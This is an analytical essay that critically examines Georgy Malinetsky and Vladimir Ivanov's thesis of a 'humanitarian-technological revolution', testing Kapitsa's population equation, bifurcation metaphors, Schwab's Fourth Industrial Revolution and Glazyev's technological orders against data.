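# Georgy Malinetsky on the humanitarian-technological revolution and new technological orders

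## Malinetsky and the theory of self-organisation

Georgy Malinetsky is a Russian mathematician who heads the department for modelling nonlinear processes at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. With the economist Vladimir Ivanov and others, he argues that the world is going through a "humanitarian-technological revolution", a passage from industrial to post-industrial society that centres on people rather than machines. "Humanitarian" translates the Russian гуманитарный, which refers to people, society and the humanities, not aid. The thesis draws on an older idea of successive technological orders, sets of linked industries that each dominate an economy for some decades. Its concepts of forks and instabilities come from the mathematical theory of self-organisation, Malinetsky's field since the 1980s.

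Malinetsky came to social questions from physics. According to a colleague's birthday notice, *70 лет Георгию Геннадьевичу Малинецкому* (Podlazov, 2026), he went to school in Ufa, earned a physics degree from Moscow State University in 1979, and did graduate work at the Institute of Applied Mathematics under Alexander Samarsky and Sergei Kurdyumov. Malinetsky recalls in *Вызов науки* (2026), a newspaper column on science, that the institute dates from 1953 and that much of its early work served the Soviet nuclear and space projects. Kurdyumov, later its director, built a research school there around "blow-up regimes", processes in which some quantity would become infinite within a finite time. The typical case was heat in a medium that both conducts and burns. Under some conditions, the heat gathers in a few spots, where the temperature rises very quickly.

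Malinetsky's 1990 doctorate dealt with chaos in systems of this kind, where substances react and spread at the same time. Podlazov credits the work with predicting chaotic spiral waves that experimenters later found and that play a part in heart rhythm disturbances. Malinetsky then applied the methods to people and society, in models of higher education and of innovation in the Russian economy, and in a large project on risk management. Laboratory experiments could check the equations in his early work, and it is fair to ask how much of that rigour survived in everything that followed.

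Much of Malinetsky's later writing is for a general audience. He chairs the editorial boards of two book series at the Moscow publisher URSS, *Synergetics: From Past to Future* and *Future Russia*, which together have more than 150 volumes. He publishes articles in academic journals of philosophy and culture, and also in the newspaper *Zavtra*, founded by the nationalist writer Alexander Prokhanov. His October column in *Zavtra*, *Зеркало реальности* (Malinetsky, 2026), discussed mathematics in the age of AI. He also publishes in the journal of the Izborsky Club, of which he is a member according to *Malinetskii George G*, an author profile on a physics journal's website.

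The Izborsky Club, founded in 2012, brings together intellectuals who want a strong Russian state. Laruelle (2016), in *The Izborsky Club, or the New Conservative Avant‐Garde in Russia*, describes it as the first large group of self-identified nationalists or anti-liberals to unite in one structure to try to influence the authorities. Dolgina (2025), in *В поисках консенсуса*, studied 64 reports by fifteen of its most influential members, not including Malinetsky, and found that they share phrases such as "Russian civilisation" but do not agree on what a civilisation is. Malinetsky's affiliation with the club helps to explain the audience and tone of some of his texts, with their calls for a national dream and an ideology, but it is no basis for judging whether his argument is sound.

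### The vocabulary of synergetics

The German physicist Hermann Haken gave the theory of self-organisation its other name, synergetics, from Greek words for "joint" and "action". It studies how a whole comes to have order and properties that none of its parts has, without anyone directing it from outside. Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina (2025) give an everyday example in a paper on artificial intelligence and culture. Everyone at an institute calls the management's latest proposal nonsense in the smoking room, then votes for it in the meeting hall. Nobody could have predicted the vote from the individuals' opinions. Haken also chose the name because the work would need mathematicians, engineers and scholars of the humanities to act jointly.

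An *order parameter* is one of the few leading variables that come to govern a complex system. When an audience's applause falls into a common beat, for example, each person claps a little differently but follows the beat, so anyone who knows its tempo knows most of what the hall is doing. Malinetsky (2021), in *Самоорганизация, нелинейность и теория научных революций*, writes that a person can follow only five to seven slowly changing features, while the design of a modern aircraft involves more than 1,500. The idea of order parameters therefore appeals to anyone who wants to steer a society, because if a handful of them govern the whole, following five to seven may be enough. The tempo of applause is easy to identify, but a country's order parameters would have to be demonstrated.

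A *bifurcation point* is a parameter value at which the number or the stability of a system's solutions changes. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré introduced the term in 1885, in work on how the possible shapes of a rotating mass of fluid change with its rotation. A plastic ruler shows the same thing. Press lightly on its two ends and it stays straight; press harder, and at a certain load the straight position stops being stable and the ruler bows out to the left or the right. A standard equation for such a fork is

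dx/dt = rx − x³,

where x is the sideways bend and r measures how far the load exceeds the critical one. While r is negative, the only resting state is x = 0, and it is stable. When r becomes positive, x = 0 turns unstable and two new stable states appear, at plus and minus the square root of r. Right at the fork the faintest push decides which of them the ruler takes. Once it has bowed, the same push hardly moves it.

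The *forecast horizon* is the time beyond which prediction fails because small errors have grown too large. Malinetsky's 2019 article in the Izborsky Club's journal, *Может ли Россия пройти сквозь «чёрную дыру»?*, puts it at two to three weeks for the weather. The idea rests on the work of the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who found in 1963 that even a very simple model of convection magnifies tiny differences in its starting state. If errors doubled every two days, measuring ten times more precisely would extend the horizon by less than a week.

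Malinetsky draws the same lesson from forks and from chaos, that small causes can have large effects. In a chaotic system this is true nearly all the time, but in a system with a fork it is true mainly near the fork. An argument that the present generation faces a special choice therefore depends on forks, because chaos alone would make every decade equally decisive.

### Kapitsa's population equation

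Behind the thesis there is one explicit model of human history, and it comes from the physicist Sergei Kapitsa. Malinetsky and colleagues introduce it by way of Thomas Malthus. In Malthus's law the growth of a population is proportional to its size N:

dN/dt = αN.

The solution is exponential, so the population doubles again and again in the same span of time. According to Malinetsky and colleagues, species from amoebas to elephants grow like this when resources are plentiful, but humanity for more than 200,000 years did not. Its growth followed the square of its size:

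dN/dt = N²/(K²τ).

Here τ is 42 years, an average time characteristic of a human life, and K is 67,000, which they describe as the effective size of a group that shows the collective traits of human community. If the population doubles, its growth quadruples. They attribute this to co-operation, since people can enlist strangers to help them and pass life-saving techniques from region to region and from one generation to the next. The formula has some intuitive appeal because the number of possible pairs in a population also grows roughly as N².

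To solve the equation, divide both sides by N² and integrate. This gives 1/N = (T − t)/(K²τ), where the starting population fixes the constant T, and therefore

N = K²τ/(T − t).

The 2025 paper sets T at the year 2025. Its printed formula uses t − T instead of T − t, which would make the population negative in every earlier year. With the correct sign, the population is K²τ, about 188.5 billion, divided by the number of years left until 2025.

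| Year | Years left to 2025 | Kapitsa's formula | Actual population (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 225 | 0.84 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 1900 | 125 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 65 | 2.9 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 35 | 5.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 25 | 7.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 5 | 38 billion | 7.8 billion |

The formula has only two adjustable numbers, yet it fits almost two centuries strikingly well. An exponential could not match this fit, because the doubling time kept shrinking. On Kapitsa's curve, each doubling takes half the time left before the curve becomes infinite. The doubling from 1775 to 1900 took 125 years, the next takes about 62, and the one after that about 31. The fit collapses after 1990, and by 2020 the formula is too high by a factor of nearly five.

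Population totals still seemed to fit the curve in 1990, but the growth rate had departed from it at least a decade earlier. On the curve, the yearly growth rate equals 1/(T − t), so it should have been 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2.9 per cent in 1990 and 20 per cent in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell to about 1 per cent by 2020.

I would also be careful with the long past.

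There is very little evidence for the claim about 200,000 years. The formula gives some 940,000 people for that date, and no census exists to check the figure. For the year 1000 it gives about 180 million, well below the usual estimates of 250 to 350 million. Using a single N² for the planet also treats humanity as one pool of contacts, although the peoples of the Americas and Eurasia lived apart for thousands of years. The population totals also cannot support the meanings that Malinetsky and colleagues give the constants, because K and τ enter the solution only through the product K²τ. For example, a K of 134,000 and a τ of 10.5 years would produce exactly the same curve.

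This would not surprise Kurdyumov's school, which never took the infinity literally. Ivanov and Malinetsky (2019), in *Философские основания гуманитарно-технологической революции*, a paper on the philosophical foundations of the thesis, recall that mathematicians in the early twentieth century thought such solutions meaningless. Kurdyumov persuaded colleagues that they describe approximately how a system with strong positive feedback behaves while the feedback lasts. Ivanov and Malinetsky add that Kapitsa's theory was at first understood and supported only at Kurdyumov's seminar.

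Malinetsky and colleagues identify the breakdown of the curve with the demographic transition, the change from high mortality and birth rates to low ones, and call it the sharpest turn in human history. Ivanov and Malinetsky expect the population to reach about 10 billion by 2050 and not grow after that.

The transition is real and has been fast, but the equation does not predict it, because it has no term for limits of any kind. Malinetsky and colleagues describe the limiting factors only in words. Any curve that grows towards infinity must fail on a finite planet, so we can learn little about the cause from its failure, and nothing yet about culture or technology.

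### The turning point

Malinetsky relies on the American sociologist Daniel Bell, whose book on post-industrial society came out in 1973, to describe the periods before and after the turn. Bell held that history can be divided along different axes. The stages are feudalism, capitalism and socialism along the axis of property, and pre-industrial, industrial and post-industrial society along the axis of knowledge. People deal mainly with nature in the pre-industrial phase, with machines and manufactured things in the industrial phase, and with one another and with knowledge in the post-industrial phase. Malinetsky has the pre-industrial phase last until the twentieth century and the industrial phase occupy the twentieth century, with the technologically leading countries now entering the post-industrial phase. These dates are rough at best, since the same article places the first industrial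 revolution between 1760 and the 1840s.

Malinetsky writes that the world is now at the bifurcation point between the industrial age and whatever comes next. Ivanov and Malinetsky conclude that a clear view of the goal changes the odds of the different futures and is itself a way of steering. In the ruler example, a small constant push h changes the equation to dx/dt = rx − x³ + h, and near the fork the sign of h determines which branch the ruler takes. A shared goal would play the same role in society.

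Malinetsky's account of the present depends on a bifurcation, which mathematicians define for equations. To find one, you need a variable, a law for how it changes, and a parameter whose critical value you can calculate. Nobody has written down such an equation for the passage from industrial to post-industrial society, so nobody can say whether it has a bifurcation, where the bifurcation lies, or how many branches leave it. The account's one worked model, Kapitsa's equation, has a date at which the solution blows up but no bifurcation, since the solutions keep the same form if K or τ is changed to any other positive value.

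Malinetsky's texts suggest a reply. The 2019 article discusses bifurcation under the heading of metaphors for a new reality, and acknowledges that the word passed from mathematicians to scholars of the humanities and then to politicians and journalists. The 2021 paper places synergetics where knowledge of a subject, mathematical modelling and philosophical reflection meet. A term can be useful there before anyone has the equation, because it prompts people to look for instabilities and to stop assuming that history has only one possible course. Kurdyumov similarly advised that if the principles are the same everywhere, they should be studied on the simplest models.

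This seems reasonable as a defence of a way of thinking. But Ivanov and Malinetsky sometimes use the term to support stronger claims. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have avoided collapse if its leaders had studied their society properly and known the risks, arguing that small, precise actions can be decisive at a bifurcation point. A metaphor cannot support this claim about what would have happened. That would require an equation and a measurable parameter, as Poincaré had for spinning bodies.

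## The case for a revolution centred on people

The theory of a humanitarian-technological revolution began with Ivanov. Malinetsky credits him with it in a 2021 article on culture and the humanities, citing a paper that Ivanov published alone in 2017. Ivanov presented the theory at a Moscow conference on designing the future in *The Humanitarian and Technological Revolution as a Global Challenge* (2018), also as sole author. In a collection by Malinetsky, Ivanov and colleagues, Ivanov wrote the chapter on the revolution, while Malinetsky wrote chapters on digital reality and the digital economy. The two also edited a 2018 volume on the subject with S. N. Sirenko and published a joint article on its philosophical foundations in 2019. Malinetsky's contribution seems to be the theory of self-organisation, with its forks and its moment of choice. When Ivanov sets out the theory alone in *Контуры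 нового мирового уклада* (2020), he argues mostly from the history of states, money and industry.

Ivanov and Malinetsky also define the revolution differently. For Ivanov, it is science, technology and culture developing together to meet human needs. Malinetsky writes that earlier revolutions changed technology or society, while this one changes human beings themselves. A country could therefore go through Ivanov's revolution without gene editing, as long as its culture kept pace with its science and technology, while Malinetsky's definition would include gene editing even if culture fell far behind.

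It is also unclear whether the revolution has started. In 2019 Ivanov and Malinetsky both described it as under way. In *Глобализация 4.0. Стратегический выбор* (2025), they write that it must take place, ask whether it is possible, and concede that Daniel Bell's post-industrial scenario has not come true so far. They are now closer to advocating the revolution than forecasting it, and evidence that would support a forecast may have little bearing on what they now argue.

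### From material limits to human ones

Ivanov and Malinetsky start from the naval saying that a squadron moves at the speed of its slowest ship. For most of history, material production was what held society back, and the weak point of production was energy. They expect technology to remove this limit, probably quite soon, so that the remaining limits will lie in society and in people. They also see the world at a fork, where a clear goal can change which future comes about. The choice of goals therefore becomes decisive, as do the education and culture that goals come from.

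The first step is the weakest. Ivanov and Malinetsky give no calculation for the end of the energy limit, and more than 600 million people still have no electricity. Malinetsky also describes a severe material limit elsewhere, which counts against this step. In a 2020 article on the ideology of the future, he warns that the biosphere stopped repairing itself in the 1980s, and that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa would need several Earths to reach present levels of consumption per person, presumably those of rich countries.

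The argument would be stronger if it left energy aside. Malinetsky recalls that world leaders at the 1992 Rio summit agreed on a list of global threats that no country could handle alone, and he writes that no practical steps followed. That goes too far, since the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, already in force by then, has worked well. But people often know what to do about a shared problem, have much of the equipment, and still cannot agree. In such cases, a lack of co-operation holds back progress more than scarce resources do.

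Malinetsky also cites statistics that attribute 90 per cent of accidents in the air and 70 per cent at sea to people rather than equipment. These figures need careful interpretation, since the human share can grow when machines improve. If machines and people each cause 50 accidents a year, and engineers then prevent 40 of the mechanical ones, the human share rises from 50 to 83 per cent, although nobody has become more careless. This fits the squadron argument quite well, because human limits become more apparent once mechanical ones are reduced.

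The last step, from goals to education, rests on a chain of reasoning that Malinetsky uses in several texts. Lenin called politics a concentrated expression of economics. Malinetsky adds that an economy is the mass use of technologies by trained specialists, that training comes from education, and that technologies come from science and ultimately from culture. So anyone who wants to change politics for the long term should begin with schools and laboratories. In the 2021 article, Malinetsky suggests that teaching may become the main profession of the century.

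This is a good argument for education, but it would have been equally good in 1900, and it does little to support the humanities in particular. The school results that worry Malinetsky most are largely in mathematics and science. One example is a group of final-year master's students, future engineers, none of whom could explain why the Earth does not fall into the Sun, a gap that better physics lessons would fix.

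Ivanov and Malinetsky complain that the Russian government leaves out the humanities, since none of its eight approved research priorities and 27 critical technologies concerns them. That list dates from 2011. A national strategy adopted in 2016 has a priority on society's response to major challenges that expressly includes the methods of the humanities and social sciences. Dynkin, who chaired the council responsible, described this priority in *Социально-гуманитарное измерение ответов на большие вызовы* (2019). The complaint was therefore out of date about the government's stated priorities, though it may still be fair about funding.

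### Frolov, Moiseev and Stepin

Ivanov and Malinetsky present the theory as building on the work of four Soviet and Russian thinkers. One, Malinetsky's teacher Kurdyumov, contributed the theory of self-organisation. Another, the philosopher Ivan Frolov, contributed the plan for a unified science of man that would join the natural sciences, the humanities and even art. Frolov founded an academic Institute of Man for this purpose, but it was much smaller than the plan needed.

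Two principles come from the mathematician Nikita Moiseev, whose computing centre modelled the climate after a nuclear war. The first is co-evolution, the idea that humanity may alter the biosphere but must change itself at the same time, since it cannot live without the biosphere. The second is compromise between civilisations, which Moiseev's school supported with a theory of games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss.

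Vyacheslav Stepin, a philosopher of science, contributes the idea of self-developing systems, which produce new levels of organisation that then change the levels below. When a predator first took to the air, for example, the conditions of survival changed for species on the ground. Stepin also held that scientists who study such systems must take their own goals and values into account. This suits a theory meant to influence the future it describes, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can always blame a failed forecast on a lack of effort.

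### The ecology of technologies

Ivanov's most distinctive idea is the "ecology of technologies", which dates from at least 2011. Malinetsky explains it as the study of how much culture, moral strength and responsibility people need to use a given technology. He says Napoleon had to win over all the marshals, three quarters of the generals and half the officers before starting a war. At Chernobyl, a handful of people with no political power changed the world within a day. Rules that were adequate when causing a disaster took thousands of people may be inadequate now that a few can cause one.

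Ivanov turns this into a simple model in which fundamental discoveries belong to everyone and engineers make technologies from them. These technologies then spread through a cultural space, only one part of which is oriented towards human development. How a technology is used depends on which part it reaches. Ivanov's example is atomic energy, whose first practical use was the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

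The country that built the bomb was also mass-producing penicillin in the same years, so it is hard to place in either part of the space. If the misuse of a technology is the only sign of a deficient culture, the model can explain every misuse afterwards but cannot predict any. To be useful, it needs a way to measure culture beforehand.

Such measures exist in some fields. After Chernobyl, nuclear regulators began to discuss "safety culture" and inspect for it, asking, for example, whether operators report their own mistakes and whether a junior engineer can halt a procedure. Inspectors can compare the answers with later accidents. Ivanov and Malinetsky apply the idea to whole societies, for which no comparable measure exists, but the narrower version seems sound and is probably the most practical part of the theory.

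### Medicine and the genome

Ivanov and Malinetsky argue that science has already turned towards people. They offer three figures as evidence, citing only a book by Malinetsky: every third scientific paper is in medicine, the price of sequencing a human genome fell 20,000-fold in a decade, and each dollar put into the Human Genome Project had brought 140 dollars of profit by the start of Barack Obama's presidency.

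The first figure is plausible on a broad definition. According to US National Science Foundation counts, the health sciences account for roughly a quarter of the world's science and engineering articles, or more than a third when combined with biology and biomedical research. However, Ivanov and Malinetsky give the share for only one year, and a turn would require it to be rising.

The second is the right order of magnitude but somewhat high. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost at about $95 million in September 2001 and a little under $8,000 in October 2011, a fall of about 12,000 times. That is still far faster than Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling of computing power every two years, which gives only a 32-fold increase in a decade.

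The third figure is based on a 2011 study by Battelle, an American research organisation, and measures economic output, not profit. Battelle estimated that the US government had spent $3.8 billion on the project, or $5.6 billion in 2010 prices, and that genomics had generated $796 billion of economic output between 1988 and 2010. Dividing $796 billion by $5.6 billion gives about 141, which Obama rounded to 140 in his 2013 State of the Union address, describing it as a return to the economy.

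Output here means sales, including those of suppliers and of the shops where employees spent their wages. If a laboratory sells a test for $100 and spends $95 on making it, the output is $100 and the profit is $5. The method also treats the whole genomics industry as a result of the project, which assumes that without it private companies would have sequenced nothing and the industry's scientists would have produced nothing elsewhere. A foundation linked to Life Technologies, a maker of sequencing equipment, paid for the study. The project was very likely a good investment, but nobody has shown that it earned 140 times its cost.

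Even if exact, the three figures would show only that biotechnology has advanced quickly, which few people doubt. Ivanov and Malinetsky must also show that people have become the object of technology in a new way, and their best support for this is gene editing. They write that humanity stands on the threshold of "autoevolution", evolution that it directs itself. That description is fair as long as nobody assumes the threshold has been crossed. So far doctors use gene editing mainly to treat patients, and the first approved therapy, for inherited blood disorders, alters blood cells, which patients do not pass on to their children.

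Malinetsky gives better evidence when he mentions in passing that social security, health and education take up a very large part of leading countries' budgets. This spending has been rising for a long time. The United States spent about 5 per cent of its national income on health in 1960 and spends more than 17 per cent now. Part of the rise comes from nursing and teaching being hard to speed up, which makes them more expensive relative to manufactured goods. But more people also now earn their living by looking after others, as Bell expected. The change has been gradual over sixty years, which fits Bell's theory better than the idea of a sudden revolution.

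### Schwab's Fourth Industrial Revolution

The main rival account comes from Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum. A review in the IMF's magazine, *Финансы и развитие* (2016), summarises his account of four industrial revolutions. The first, between 1760 and 1840, replaced muscle with mechanical power. The second brought mass production, and the third brought computers and the internet. The fourth builds on the third but is much broader, as machines become intelligent and connected to one another.

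Schwab has a strong case for putting digital technology first, and genome sequencing is part of that case. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments that computers then assemble, so cheap sequencing depends on cheap computing. Schwab cites the falling price of sequencing in his book as an example of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Since both his theory and Malinetsky's predict that fall, it can't show which theory is right.

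Schwab also compares the three largest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three largest in Silicon Valley in 2014. The Detroit companies had revenues of about $250 billion and 1.2 million employees. The Silicon Valley companies had nearly the same revenues with about 137,000 employees, and their stock market value was about thirty times as high. Ivanov and Malinetsky unintentionally add to this evidence. The five most valuable companies they list are all in information technology or online commerce. Their list of great projects by which Russia could change the course of globalisation starts with the information and telecommunications space, followed by biology and artificial intelligence.

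The contrast between a revolution of machines and one of people is also weaker than it looks. Schwab writes that the new technologies change who we are as well as what we do, which is close to Malinetsky's definition, and his book ends by calling them "tools made by people for people". Ivanov's table of revolutions lists the digital one at the start of this century and the humanitarian-technological one "after 2009", and gives both the same energy network and energy source. The technologies listed for each differ, but the later list still includes information technology, alongside energy, materials and the life sciences.

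Malinetsky has argued against the Davos view since at least 2017, when *Смыслы и ценности цифровой реальности* (Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov, 2017) contrasted the forum's technological future with an alternative. One objection is that the Davos view belongs to an older way of thinking. In the 2020 article, Malinetsky complains that popular histories of the future all begin with industrial technology and project it onto society, when the decisive factor will be the future that people want. Malinetsky adds elsewhere that the digital revolutions can hardly be called industrial.

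Moll, an independent critic, goes further in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*. He finds little evidence of such a revolution across social, political, cultural and economic institutions, and treats the idea as an ideology that serves elites. His argument supports Malinetsky's suspicion of Davos, but it also raises a problem for the humanitarian-technological revolution, because Ivanov and Malinetsky have not shown that their alternative is visible across those institutions either, as it should be.

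Ivanov and Malinetsky's more serious charge is that Schwab's future amounts to total social control. They base this on a list of "tipping points" for 2025 in Schwab's book. The list comes from a survey in which the forum asked some 800 executives and experts, mostly in information technology, what they expected to happen.

| Expected by 2025 | Respondents who agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
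| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91% | No; such clothing is still rare |
| 90% of people have unlimited free data storage | 91% | No; free accounts have limits |
| 1 trillion sensors connected to the internet | 89% | Far fewer; about 20 billion connected devices |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84% | Nearly; about three quarters are online |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 82% | No |

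These are forecasts, and mostly poor ones. Schwab does not recommend implanting telephones. His book lists possible harms alongside the benefits, including surveillance in the case of implants. *Специфика системного подхода к содержанию четвертой промышленной революции* (Shcherbakova, 2020), a critical Russian review, also notes that the book covers both positive and negative effects. Schwab's recommendations are much vaguer. He calls for more public awareness, a shared positive story about the changes, and reform of institutions to keep up with them.

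Ivanov and Malinetsky find a harsher plan in Schwab's 2020 book on the pandemic, written with Thierry Malleret. They say it outlines global social control, very high inequality and a world government. Schwab and Malleret do call for stronger global governance and for companies to serve more than their shareholders. But they want closer co-operation between states rather than a world government, and they describe surveillance after the pandemic as a danger. Ivanov and Malinetsky's slogan for the Davos scenario, "the future belongs to the few", is their own wording.

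The danger of mass surveillance is real. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that intelligence agencies collected communications data on a vast scale, which ordinary phones made possible without a trillion sensors. One can reasonably criticise Schwab's judgement as too relaxed about who will own the data, but the charge of planning total control needs evidence of intent, which a list of predictions does not provide.

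### Idle time and Russia's digital economy

In 2019 Ivanov and Malinetsky applied the theory to Russia. They concluded that the projects in the country's digital economy programme would do little for production or efficiency, and would instead serve as a "social regulator", a way to occupy the free time of millions of people for whom industry, agriculture and management have no place.

The programme, which the government approved in 2017, had other stated aims. By 2024 it was to bring fast broadband to 97 per cent of households and raise the number of information technology graduates to 120,000 a year. Official statements can conceal or omit the real aims, so the verdict has to be based on what computers do in practice.

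Ivanov and Malinetsky support their case with evidence on American productivity and time spent online. US growth in multifactor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital cannot explain, peaked at 2.5 per cent a year in the 1960s and, they write, never recovered after falling in the early 1970s. Internet users spend an average of more than six hours a day online. In a Russian survey of 1,600 adults in July 2023, users of social networks and messengers spent four and a half hours a day on them, and nearly half of all respondents admitted to some dependence on the internet.

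The productivity measure is a poor test of computers. In its usual form,

growth of output = growth of A + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour,

where A is multifactor productivity and α is capital's share of income. A computer is capital. If a firm buys more computers and produces more as a result, much of the gain goes into the second term and never appears in A. American productivity also grew faster for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and economists generally give computers much of the credit. Computers did disappoint many early hopes, but it does not follow that their main function is to use up time.

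The time people spend online is a serious matter, though some of it is work and some replaces time once spent watching television. Ivanov was more careful when writing alone, and in 2020 left open whether digital technology had raised productivity or improved life, or had only created new sources of profit. Ivanov called for special studies to find out.

The claim that millions of people have no place in the economy is harder to support. Russian unemployment was below 5 per cent in 2019 and below 3 per cent in 2024, when employers complained of a shortage of workers. The claim is based on Malinetsky's statement that, of every 100 working people in developed countries, two are in agriculture, ten in industry and thirteen in management. That makes 25, and in the 2020 article Malinetsky writes that the leading countries have room for only a quarter of the working-age population in these fields.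 But the other 75 have jobs in services. They include the nurses, doctors and teachers whose work, according to Malinetsky's theory, matters most in a society centred on people.

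## Technological orders and NBIC convergence

Malinetsky's "sixth technological order" comes from a line of Russian economics that began with Nikolai Kondratiev, who ran a Moscow institute that studied business conditions in the 1920s. Kondratiev compared prices, interest rates, wages and output in the leading economies since the late eighteenth century, and saw long upswings and downswings that together took about fifty years. He had data for only two and a half of these waves. In 1939 the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter linked the waves to bursts of invention, and in the 1980s Sergei Glazyev, later an adviser to Vladimir Putin, began to work out which industries rise and fall together.

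### How one order replaces another

Glazyev starts from the fact that industries depend on one another. A car plant needs sheet steel, rubber and oil refineries, and its customers need roads. Such industries grow together and reach the limits of their growth together, so an economy advances in large steps. Glazyev (2012), in *Современная теория длинных волн в развитии экономики*, calls each self-sustaining set of industries a technological order. Its *core* is the group of linked basic industries. Its *key factor* is the innovation that creates the core, such as the microchip in the fifth order. Its *carrier industries* use the key factor heavily and spread it through the economy.

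The distinctions are sometimes hard to apply. Glazyev classes car manufacturing as a carrier of the fifth order because it buys chips but supplies no technology to the core. He puts aviation in the core, partly because cheap air freight made just-in-time delivery possible, but container ships would seem to qualify on the same grounds.

An order's growth roughly follows a logistic curve,

dy/dt = gy(1 − y/L),

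where y is output, g the initial growth rate and L the ceiling that the market allows. Growth is nearly exponential while y is small and stops as y approaches L. Glazyev joins two such curves, one for the decades when the new industries live in the shadow of the old ones and one for the decades when they lead. The whole life of an order takes about a century, and its dominance about forty years.

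The new technologies exist long before they become economically important. At first they survive in niches such as weapons and space, because firms rarely adopt radically new methods while the old ones are still profitable. Then markets fill up and improvements become more expensive. (Glazyev cites Grosch's law as saying that a machine twice as good costs four times as much. The computer pioneer Herbert Grosch said nearly the reverse, that twice the money buys four times the computing power. The point about diminishing returns does not depend on the law.) A jump in energy prices makes many of the old industries unprofitable. Their owners stop investing, and the money they withdraw goes into financial speculation until the bubble bursts. The remaining money goes into the new industries, which after roughly a decade of depression are large enough to revive economic growth.

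Glazyev's main example is the oil shock of 1973, after which capital moved into electronics. By the mid-1980s output of information and communications goods was growing by 25 to 30 per cent a year, a pace it kept up for two decades. The oil price explains the trouble of heavy industry quite well, but much less about why firms bought computers, which were already getting cheaper every year and had been selling well since the 1960s.

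The dates below for the first five orders come from Aseeva's *Аксиологические приоритеты VI технологического уклада* (2017), a philosopher's study of the values that should guide the sixth order. The date for the sixth comes from Glazyev and Kosakyan's *Состояние и перспективы формирования 6-го технологического уклада в российской экономике* (2024). The periods overlap because each order starts developing within the previous one.

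| Order | Dates | Leading technologies |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1770–1850 | Textile machines, iron smelting, water power |
| Second | 1830–1900 | Steam engines, railways |
| Third | 1880–1950 | Electricity, chemicals, oil, telephone and radio |
| Fourth | 1930–1990 | Mass motoring, jet aircraft, nuclear power, organic chemistry |
| Fifth | 1970–2020 | Microelectronics, computers, telecommunications |
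| Sixth | From about 2010 | Biotechnology, new medicine, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence |

### NBIC convergence

The usual description of the sixth order's technologies comes from the United States. In December 2001 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held a workshop near Washington on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Mihail Roco, who led the American nanotechnology programme, and the sociologist William Bainbridge edited the 2002 report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. They argued that living and non-living matter have the same building blocks at the scale of a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre, so engineers could increasingly use the same tools on both. Computers would handle the data, and cognitive science would show how to help the mind. Conferences in Los Angeles, New York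 and Hawaii followed, and in 2013 a second large volume extended the idea to society as a whole.

Moderna's and Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccines combine two of the NBIC fields. Biotechnology supplied the active ingredient, messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making a protein. On its own, the RNA is nearly useless as a medicine, because enzymes in the body quickly destroy it and it cannot easily enter a cell. The manufacturers therefore use nanotechnology to enclose it in fatty particles about 100 nanometres across. A cell takes the particle into a small acidic compartment, where the acid gives some of the fats a positive charge. The charged fats break open the compartment's wall, and the RNA escapes into the cell, which begins to make the protein.

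The workshop's forecasts were less successful. One of its twenty leading ideas was that everyone on Earth would have instant access to the information they needed, in a form that suited them. Participants surveyed by the organisers in 2005 expected this to happen around 2015. About two fifths of the world's people used the internet in 2015.

NBIC is a list of promising research fields, drawn up largely by people who fund and carry out research. It includes no theory of when the four fields will dominate an economy, and Russian writers take that timing from Glazyev. In Russia the physicist Mikhail Kovalchuk added an S for social and humanitarian technologies, making it NBICS. Aseeva says this brings philosophers, psychologists and linguists into work on the mind. She also wants scholars of the humanities to assess new technologies before anyone finances them, while a technological order is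 young enough to change course.

### Which technologies will lead

Malinetsky includes humanitarian technologies among the leaders of the sixth order. In a 2012 text that Aseeva quotes, Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov say that the leading industries will probably be biotechnology, nanotechnology, new medicine, "high humanitarian technologies", new ways of using natural resources, full-scale virtual reality, robotics and cognitive technologies. In his 2024 article on science policy, Malinetsky narrows the list and writes that health care and biotechnology will apparently be the key to the sixth order. He is commenting on the priorities in a speech by President Putin, and gives no date.

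Humanitarian technologies fit awkwardly into such a list. Glazyev and Kosakyan divide the sixth order into nine clusters, including medicine, artificial intelligence and 3D printing, none of them humanitarian. The closest product whose sales they track is online university education. Teaching and management are also very old, so to count them as leading industries of a new order, Malinetsky would have to say which new methods they involve and how to measure the spread of those methods.

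Glazyev (2010) reached a similar view of the sixth order by different reasoning. In *Перспективы становления в мире нового VI технологического уклада*, he wrote that it differs from earlier orders in its markedly humanitarian character, by which he meant that health care would become the largest industry, with 15 to 20 per cent of output. The United States was already in that range when he wrote, and its share has hardly changed since, apart from a jump during the pandemic. The average for rich countries is still around 9 per cent. Glazyev set no deadline, so the forecast has not failed, but after fifteen years it is little closer to coming true.

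Glazyev's other expectations had mixed results. He was right that solar power would soon compete with coal and gas on cost and that LED lighting would spread. But he also expected demand for oil and gas to fall sharply before long, and called it madness to lay gas pipelines across the seabed. World oil consumption has since risen by about a sixth and gas consumption by more than a quarter. Russia's first pipeline under the Baltic to Germany carried gas for more than ten years, until war and sabotage put it out of use.

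In the same article Glazyev put the core of the new order at between 3 and 7 per cent of output in developed countries, growing by 35 per cent a year. A sector that started at 5 per cent and kept growing at that rate, in an economy growing by 3 per cent, would become the entire economy in eleven years, by 2021. Growth must slow well before that, as the logistic curve allows. But the early part of a logistic curve looks much the same whether the ceiling is 10 per cent of the economy or 50, so no one could tell from the 35 per cent figure how important the new order would become.

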